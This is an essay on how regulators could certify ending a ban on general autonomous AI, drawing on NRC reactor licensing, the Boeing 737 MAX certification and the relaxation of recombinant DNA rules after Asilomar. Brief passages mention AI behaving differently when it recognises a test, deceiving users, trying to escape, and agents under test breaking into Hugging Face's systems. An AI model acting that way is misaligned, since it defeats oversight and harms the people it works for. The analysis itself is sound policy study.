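The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump went further in his executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and that the NRC guarded against remote risks while ignoring the harm done by such caution. In effect, he accused it of keeping restrictions that were not needed. NuScale's trouble finding customers suggests that regulation only partly explains why so few reactors have entered operation.

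The order requires a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and caps the fees that the NRC can charge for a review. A reactor is not automatically approved if the NRC misses the deadline, and the NRC may still refuse it. The deadline mainly puts pressure on the NRC, though it may be suspended if the applicant is at fault. The NRC found that NuScale had applied before finishing important tests and kept changing the design during the review. If the NRC received a similar application under the 18-month deadline, it would have to reject the application or leave more issues unresolved.

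The order also required the NRC to cut the advisory committee to its legal minimum and focus it on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC announced such a rule in November 2026, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). The public may comment until 17 December, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). Ho Nieh, who ran the NRC's reactor office during the NuScale review and now chairs the commission, said the rule would focus the committee's expertise where it matters most. The committee's chairman also supported the rule. A first-of-its-kind reactor like NuScale's would still qualify for review. But someone must choose the important issues in advance, and reviewers may find them only through a broad review.

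The NRC has also changed other rules. Part 53, an alternative licensing route for a wider range of reactor types, was in force by July 2026. That month, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a further 553-page proposal. Newsroom America reported that in October the NRC adopted a rule to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months.

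The executive order makes the NRC rewrite its regulations with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, although Congress set the agency up to be independent. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. One argument for closer control is that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency's delays more easily than they can a commissioner. But if commissioners can lose their jobs over an unwelcome vote, their approval is weaker evidence that a reactor is safe. An AI certifier would face the same problem whenever a government wanted the ban to end.

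### What an AI regulator could borrow

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) draws on nuclear safety to argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. NuScale's steam generators are an example of this burden of proof. The NRC could object to the tubes without proving that they would break, because NuScale had not shown that they would hold.

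The use of a second group of experts is also worth copying. The boron problem is good evidence for this, because the committee's intervention led to a change to a design that the staff had been studying for years. An AI committee would need the right to see the developer's evidence and to publish its advice before the decision, even if it had no veto.

A regulator could approve one AI system, with specified safeguards, and keep the ban for everything else, whereas raising a treaty's training limit loosens the ban for every developer at once. Once the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission certifies a reactor design, other companies can use it, but each must still obtain its own licence, so the commission can also examine the company that will run the plant.

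The NRC has something like the supervised exception that an AI ban might need. An October 2026 rule lets applicants for commercial licences use test results from demonstration reactors run under the energy and war departments. Applicants must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A government laboratory could likewise build a restricted AI system and give its results to the regulator. The most dangerous decision would then be whether to let the laboratory build the system, and the regulator might have no part in that decision.

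### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactor engineers understand the physics well enough to know what evidence they lack. For example, NuScale had tested its flow devices only with water moving forwards, and the NRC could point out that the water might also flow backwards. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which abilities or faults will appear in a larger system, so they can easily miss an important test. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a valve cannot do.

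An AI certifier would also lack failure data comparable to the nuclear regulator's. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but nobody has a failure rate for a kind of AI that nobody has built. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung 2024) argues that limits on risk are the more principled basis for decisions, but that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide much on their own. It recommends using risk limits to help set limits on capabilities, and relying mainly on the capability limits for now. A certifier could follow this advice, but it would give up much of what makes the nuclear goals attractive.

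A reactor design also stays largely fixed. NRC rules sort the details of a certified design into tiers and specify which changes need new approval. An AI regulator could similarly certify one exact version of a model and its software, and require a new review if the developer retrained it or gave it new tools. But *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2024) argues that safety depends heavily on how people use a model. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud. This argument is strongest for misuse and weaker for a ban motivated by what an autonomous system might do by itself, although the system's access to money, computers and other tools would matter there too.

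The NRC's practice of certifying a design with some issues left open may be the part of its process least suited to AI. The NRC could certify NuScale's reactor before the design of a shielding wall was finished because the wall had little effect on the rest of the plant. Faults in a neural network are much harder to isolate, so a regulator that did not know why a model sometimes deceived its users could hardly leave that issue open and certify the rest of the model.

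The advisory committee accepted that some uncertainty about NuScale's steam generators would remain until someone built and ran a module. That uncertainty is tolerable for a reactor because an accident at the first plant would be terrible but limited, and engineers could learn from it before building more. If Scher and colleagues are right that humanity could not recover from a failure of advanced AI, a regulator would have to gain most of its confidence before the first system ran, when it would have the least evidence.

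## Checks delegated to the developer, as with the Boeing 737 MAX

The NRC's staff run their own calculations on a reactor, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, leaves much of the equivalent work to the manufacturer. US law lets the FAA delegate tests, inspections and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a company sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. Boeing pays the engineers in its unit, but they must judge its designs as the FAA would.

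The FAA delegates checks to Boeing because of staff numbers, expertise and cost. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, put Boeing's unit for delegated checks at about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. To do all the work itself, the FAA would have to hire hundreds of specialists at public expense, presumably many of them from Boeing. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel did not object. It thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved.

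### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two sensors on the fuselage measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If the measured angle became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

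Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a more powerful version. Slow air exerts less force on the tail, so this version had to move the stabiliser about four times as far each time it activated.

Boeing had analysed the safety of MCAS under Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the later revisions. Boeing saw no need for a new assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

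The original assessment had weaknesses of its own:

- **Probability.** Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To meet this limit, it multiplied the chance of a system failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range. A failure rate of one in 10,000 was then good enough. The panel said this was not a standard method.
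- **Sensors.** Boeing studied a case in which one sensor failed and the other gave false readings. It had already rated this catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. That left out the much likelier case of a single faulty sensor.
- **Pilots.** Boeing assumed that crews would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. It also assumed that they would fully correct each activation, so that several would be no worse than one.

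On 29 October 2018 one faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft a day earlier, but the crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

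### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Boeing also made MCAS look less important than it was. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing employees agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that presenting it as new would mean a "greater certification and training impact". One of the engineers who represented the FAA agreed to this. Hours after the managers approved the more powerful version in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who consented did not know about the redesign.

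In June 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported on the information missing from the 737 MAX's certification. Boeing never submitted certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but its certification engineers did not. The FAA examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

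In 2015, one of Boeing's delegated engineers asked whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activations. The House committee found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. Four delegated engineers knew that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the test, and the committee acknowledged that not all of these failures to inform the FAA broke the rules.

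Pressure from the employer may explain some of them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated engineers who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under Boeing's procedures, they were supposed to try to settle a problem inside the unit before involving FAA experts. If they did speak to the FAA, they had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

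The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Two senior Republicans on the House committee had stressed the same point, according to AJOT, but added that the assumptions behind the decisions needed another look. The Democratic staff thought two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the system itself was broken. If both the inspector general and the Democratic staff are right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough to prevent the crashes.

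### Ending the grounding, country by country

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. The FAA kept it grounded for 20 months, until November 2020.

The review summarised by the FAA (2022) addressed three main faults in MCAS: its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. The revised software compares both sensors, activates once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The FAA's own test pilots flew the aircraft, and the agency appointed independent experts to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). Even so, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. An assumption about reaction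 time was among those that had failed in the original certification.

Other authorities had largely relied on the FAA's original certificate, but they did not automatically accept its decision to end the grounding. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency did its own review and test flights and cleared the aircraft in January 2021. It let crews disable a false stall warning that might distract them, and it temporarily barred the aircraft from certain precision landings. China's regulator approved the design changes in December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023, nearly four years after the grounding. Safety may not fully explain the delay, since China and the United States were also in a trade dispute.

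The separate reviews gave passengers a second check on the FAA. They also protected the countries that waited, because an aircraft barred from European airspace could not crash there. A country that kept its own ban on general autonomous AI would have much less protection from a system built elsewhere.

### Delegation after the 2020 reform act

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature. The agency also approves the appointment of delegated engineers, who may contact the FAA directly.

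The act allows larger fines for pressuring these engineers, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

The FAA approves an aircraft design once, and each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production of the model to 38 a month. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the limit had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026.

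The FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates in steps. From September 2025, the two issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, they had made comparable findings about production quality, according to the FAA (2026), and Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on 20 July 2026. The comparison is good evidence that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the FAA's. But it cannot reveal faults that both missed, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them.

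The FAA has been more cautious about designs. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and other critical areas (FAA 2026).

### What a delegation rule for AI would need

AI developers already do much of the work that a safety finding would rest on, including most of the testing of their models before release. Government institutes and independent evaluators test some models too, usually for a short time and with access that the developer controls.

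| Part of the finding | Main evidence today | What a regulator could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Developer's tests, with some outside testing | The tests, using its own tasks |
| Whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test | Developer's experiments | The experiments, given full access to the model |
| Whether safeguards prevent misuse | Attacks by the developer's staff and by outsiders | The attacks |
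| How the developer trained it | Developer's records | Very little, because another training run could cost as much as the first |
| How it behaves in use inside the company | Developer's logs | Nothing, though it could inspect the logs |

The last two rows are the hardest to check, and a regulator would depend on complete records for both.

A delegation rule should require developers to disclose all design changes, not just those they consider important. Boeing would have complied with a rule that covered only "significant" changes, because it had decided that the low-speed version of MCAS needed no new assessment. An AI developer could make the same mistake after retraining a tested model or giving it new tools. Developers change their models too often for each change to get a full review, so they should log every change and let the regulator decide which ones need new tests.

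Delegated engineers would need protection from their employer. The regulator could approve their appointment and dismissal, and let them report a concern without telling a manager. Their pay matters too. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing gave the 737 MAX's chief engineer stock after the first flight as a reward for keeping to schedule. Many employees of AI companies own shares that could become much more valuable if a ban ended, so anyone certifying on the regulator's behalf should probably have to give up their shares.

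The regulator's own staff should also repeat some of the tests, chosen after the developer has submitted its results. To find out what both sides miss, a third party could train a hidden fault into a test model and see whether either team finds it, a check that was missing from the FAA's alternate weeks.

The regulator should not delegate the final finding that the exit criteria have been met. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA could take back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates and return it years later, when the company's record had improved. If a developer's engineers wrongly certified that general autonomous AI was safe, withdrawing their authority afterwards might achieve very little.

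### Whether an outsider can certify at all

A common reply is that a regulator without the developers' expertise has to delegate, because it cannot certify anything itself. The 737 MAX case partly supports this. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the international panel found the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. An AI regulator could be further behind, because the leading developers have unpublished methods, far more computing power, and the money to pay researchers much more than a government can.

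But any competent aviation engineer could have asked the most important question about MCAS, which was what would happen if the sensor failed, and one of Boeing's did. The FAA's certification engineers mainly lacked information and time. With AI the right question may be much less obvious, so a regulator would need some people skilled enough to have worked on the systems. It would need fewer of them than the developer, because checking a safety case takes less work than building the system and writing the case.

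The reply therefore supports delegating tests, but gives little reason to let the developer decide what the results mean. A regulator that could not tell a sound safety case from a bad one would only repeat the developer's opinion. Governments could pay for specialists with a levy on developers, or share them between countries, as the aviation authorities did for their review of the 737 MAX. A regulator should not certify that the ban may end until it has enough of these specialists. That rule would give opponents of AI a reason to underfund the regulator, so the law that creates the ban should also secure the regulator's budget.

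## Rules relaxed in stages, as with recombinant DNA after Asilomar

American officials loosened restrictions on recombinant DNA research in stages, much as the FAA later returned Boeing's authority to issue certificates. Researchers assemble recombinant DNA from the genes of different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some of this work. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of it in the United States, issued detailed rules that let most experiments proceed. By about 1985 nearly 90 percent of experiments were exempt from those rules, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*.

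### A pause with two ways out

Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford made the request in a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so the new genes might spread to people. The signatories admitted that they had few data and were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Compliance was voluntary but universal, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

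Under the letter's terms, the pause would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second option made an early exit possible, because devising containment took much less time than measuring the risk.

Berg and his fellow organisers then held a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The organisers had invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on its possible hazards. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the pause. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked Watson what had changed in six months.

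The evidence about the hazards had changed very little, but the participants now had a better idea of how to contain them. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The panel on animal viruses at first thought existing precautions were adequate for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis, filed a minority report asking that the work wait for safer carriers. A day later the panel also endorsed biological containment, and all eight signatories agreed.

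At Asilomar, scientists who wanted to do the research set the conditions for resuming it. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a show of hands on the last morning. Participants agreed overwhelmingly that most work could resume with safeguards, though some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people opposed the final text, including Stanley Cohen, who protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The organisers redrafted the statement after the meeting and left out a section on monitoring compliance, which the participants had not discussed.

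### Containment levels and the people who chose them

NIH had set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in response to a request in the letter. The committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. It spent most of 1975 drafting permanent rules, which matched each type of experiment with a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK). EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain.

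| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air flows into the laboratory, so that microbes do not drift out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, airlocks and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
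| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed tests in animals |

The two scales worked together, with physical containment making an escape unlikely and biological containment limiting the damage if one happened. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres would contain 10^13. If all of them escaped, 100,000 might survive even if they were an EK2 strain.

The committee only advised NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, who made the decision. He insisted on a public hearing although no law required one, and he recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that many people resented this. The hearing in February 1976 led mainly to administrative changes, and he issued the guidelines that June. They prohibited some experiments, but they bound only researchers with NIH funding until other federal agencies adopted them. Congress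 considered more than a dozen bills in 1977, including some to cover private companies, and passed none.

### Thirty months without a revision

The 1976 guidelines were meant to be revised often but included no procedure for doing so. Fredrickson thought they needed changing within six months, yet they barely changed for two and a half years. Opponents of the research focused less on its hazards than on how officials would change and administer the rules. The British had adopted minimum rules that could develop case by case, while the Americans had written a long code that was harder to adjust.

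The delay hindered American researchers. While the American rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus, two European groups gained about a year's lead in that work. Researchers also needed NIH's prior approval for every change to a project already under way.

The advisory committee began its revision in January 1977. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the proposal that NIH published in July 1978 ran to 136 pages, and officials mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, ordered another hearing under his department's chief lawyer before letting NIH issue the new version that December.

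Califano also changed who gave the advice. The committee had begun with only scientists and had added two lay members in 1976, a professor of government and a bioethicist. Califano enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of subjects such as law, public attitudes or occupational health. He also took over the power to appoint members from NIH's director. Each university's biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the university. Fredrickson thought the extra consultation added only a few weeks and left even the fiercest opponents no grounds for saying that nobody had asked the public.

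The new guidelines added a revision procedure. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated it in public and voted, and the director made and published the final decision. Each change had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment", which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to relax the rules. NIH revised the guidelines about every three months from then on.

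### What persuaded the officials

The most influential evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. The experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Much of the knowledge behind this conclusion was old. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted specialists in infectious disease, who could have told them how unlikely an epidemic of K-12 was. Consulting them might have avoided much of the delay.

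NIH also paid for direct tests. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The 1974 letter had asked researchers to defer experiments of this type, so the team worked in a P4 laboratory. Opponents sued to stop the tests but lost. An AI ban might need supervised exceptions like this one.

To interpret the results, the team had to know how infectious the viral DNA was without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. The typical infective dose was still only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram, so the mice provided a sensitive test for the DNA. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times the dose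 that worked by injection, did not become infected. In the main experiment, mice also stayed free of infection after they ate or were injected with live K-12 carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy.

Critics questioned the choice of test. Grist, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, quotes a transcript in which scientists discussed using known pathogens instead of a weakened strain. One speaker thought this made more scientific sense but would be politically unwise. Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours, although NIH told the press in 1979 that the research was "perfectly safe". The tumours contradict that description, although a few tumours under artificial conditions would not prove that laboratory work was dangerous. The tests supported the narrower claim that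 one tumour virus became much less infectious when put into K-12. This was useful because most laboratories used K-12, but it did not show what would happen with a more robust host.

The remaining evidence was the lack of accidents. By the mid-1980s, laboratories had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments without "a sniffle", as Alexander Rich of MIT repeated in the National Academies account. If *n* independent experiments cause no harm, the rate of harm is probably below 3/*n*, since a higher rate would have given at least a 95 percent chance of one or more cases. For 100,000 experiments, that limit is about one in 33,000, which is reassuring if the harm is a sick laboratory worker but much less so if it is an epidemic. Most of the experiments were also ones the rules allowed, often under containment, and a cancer might take decades to appear.

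The polyoma results appeared in journals in 1979, after the first relaxation. Officials therefore first loosened the rules mainly on expert judgement, and used the experiments to support later steps.

### Exemptions, and a failed attempt to end the obligation

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes the main revisions. NIH first lowered the required containment, then gave up most of its central review, and then exempted the most common experiments entirely.

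| Revision | Change | Experiments affected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, and the first exemptions | Only the least hazardous classes became exempt |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, with notice to a local committee instead of NIH | About 80 percent of studies used K-12 |
| November 1980 | No federal registration or review where the guidelines already set a containment level | About 97 percent of permitted experiments |
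| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | About 80 percent of studies used K-12 |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory with NIH funding | Nearly 90 percent exempt by about 1985 |

Central review had caught at least one serious omission, in an application to use DNA from a species that makes a potent nerve toxin. The applicant did not mention the toxin, but a committee member who happened to know the species pointed it out, and the committee turned the application down. After November 1980, local committees were mostly responsible for catching such mistakes, and they were less likely to have the right specialist.

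In April 1981 two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter. The advisory committee sent the idea to a working group, which rejected the voluntary part. Baltimore offered a compromise in September, and the committee published its own version for comment in December. Three days later Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, published an alternative that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee chose Gottesman's version by 17 to 3, and NIH's acting director accepted it.

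Publishing a proposal before the vote gave the committee time to reconsider. By then, most researchers were already exempt and had little reason to fight the remaining rules, so the committee could also easily keep the system compulsory.

Industry stayed outside the compulsory system. In May 1979 the committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to extend the obligation to institutions without NIH funds. Califano went ahead with a voluntary scheme instead, and NIH could not punish a company that broke the rules. By 1983, according to Talbot, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH.

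### The citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied it. The board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker, a doctor and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

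The board's work is good evidence that lay people can follow a technical dispute if they have enough time and hear from both sides. It is weaker evidence that they could have written the safety rules themselves, because NIH had already written most of them. But the board did determine whether the people living near the laboratories would accept the remaining risk, which the scientists could not do for it.

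### A pause that ended when a review panel existed

The US government later paused some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and ended the pause differently. In October 2014, after laboratory accidents and a dispute over publishing work on H5N1 bird flu, the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework under which a panel would review risky proposals individually, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

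The pause ended once a procedure existed, as Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI would, and nobody had to find that the research had become safer. The restrictions on recombinant DNA, by contrast, loosened largely because of a finding about the K-12 strain of E. coli, which anyone could check and which remained true regardless of who was in office.

The government restored the restrictions in May 2025. President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a stricter policy, and to end that funding in countries such as China. The order came a day before a policy from the previous administration was due to take effect. Officials had 120 days to write the replacement and missed the deadline. The order shows that a government can reverse a relaxation more than seven years later, though it cannot withdraw methods and results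 that researchers have already published.

### Learning by steps, or scientists judging themselves

The National Library of Medicine presents recombinant DNA as a success for self-regulation, in which scientists began cautiously and relaxed the rules as they learned. The order of the steps supports this account, since NIH exempted the best-understood experiments first and kept prior review for some others. Berg and other signatories came to see their early fears as exaggerated, and some scientists thought the whole exercise had been an overreaction.

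Other critics objected to who was judging. At Asilomar, a group called Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. The group asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. In August 1975, 48 biologists complained that a draft of the guidelines was weaker than the Asilomar agreement, and asked for outsiders on the advisory committee. NIH also had a conflict of interest, because its job was to promote the research it was now restricting. Califano's reforms considerably reduced the problem of scientists judging alone, but only slightly reduced NIH's conflict of interest.

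The narrow focus on accidents is harder to defend. The Asilomar organisers devoted a session to law and ethics, but the committee's task was to make experiments safe, not to ask whether scientists should eventually alter human heredity or who should own the results. Those questions could wait in 1976 because the technology was years from raising them in practice. Anyone lifting a ban on general autonomous AI could not postpone questions about mass unemployment or the concentration of power, since both might follow soon after the first systems went on sale.

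The case is also a weaker test of staged relaxation than its supporters suggest. The danger turned out to be small, so nearly all the evidence supported looser rules. NIH never had to tighten the rules after a bad result while thousands of researchers depended on the existing freedom, so a procedure that could only loosen them would have looked just as successful.

The committee continued after most of its original work had ended by moving on to human gene therapy. In 1996 NIH's director proposed abolishing it and leaving gene therapy approvals to the Food and Drug Administration, which had the legal authority, according to the Federal Register (1996). The committee kept a smaller role until 2019.

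### Why small tests may not bound the danger of AI

A small, contained experiment could reveal a lot about recombinant DNA because researchers already understood most of the organism. Talbot points out that the inserted DNA usually came to less than a thousandth of what the bacterium already had. The K-12 strain of E. coli had difficulty surviving in the human gut, and adding one gene did not change that. Growing more of the bacteria did not give them new abilities either, whereas training an AI system with ten times as much computation may give it new ones.

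Most of the work also used one host, E. coli K-12, so regulators could exempt four-fifths of all studies from the rules based on a single finding about that strain. AI has no equivalent, since developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Regulators could try to create one by approving a standard model that researchers may modify within limits. They would then need to show that no permitted modification makes it dangerous, which is much harder for a neural network than for a bacterium with known weaknesses.

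The two cases also differ in containment. Researchers could learn what they wanted from a recombinant bacterium while keeping it in the laboratory. Much of the value of general autonomous AI lies in letting it act in the world, which a test in a sealed laboratory doesn't cover. An AI system might also try to escape, whereas a bacterium escapes only by accident.

Staged relaxation could still work for AI, but much would depend on the size of the steps. If a certifier raised the limit on training computation tenfold at a time, three increases would allow a thousand times the original limit, and the certifier would have had only three chances to notice a problem. The fourth increase could be disastrous even if the first three went well. The law could require smaller steps as systems became more capable, and specify in advance which test results would restore the previous limit. NIH never needed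 such a trigger for tightening its rules, and its guidelines didn't include one.

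## International scientific panels and treaty bodies

NIH's advisory committee recommended changes to the recombinant DNA rules, and NIH's director made them. International bodies usually divide the work similarly, but the advisers are further removed from the decision. A scientific panel assesses evidence and publishes its findings, but no government has to act on them. A treaty body, normally a meeting of the member states, can change those states' obligations. A panel becomes a certifier only if a law or treaty attaches a consequence to its findings, and none yet does so for any of the international AI panels.

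### What exists for AI in 2026

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects. Their mandate excludes military AI. The same exclusion would be a serious gap for a certifier, because a state could meet every civilian condition while its defence laboratories built general autonomous AI.

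More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 for their expertise and for geographical and gender balance, with at most two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest but could not vote against only him, since the Assembly voted on the whole list at once.

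In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. This is close to a finding that the first condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a scientific consensus on safety and control, has not been met. In September the panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable either. A panel that only assesses evidence does not have to decide whether that much uncertainty is a reason to keep the ban, but a certifier would.

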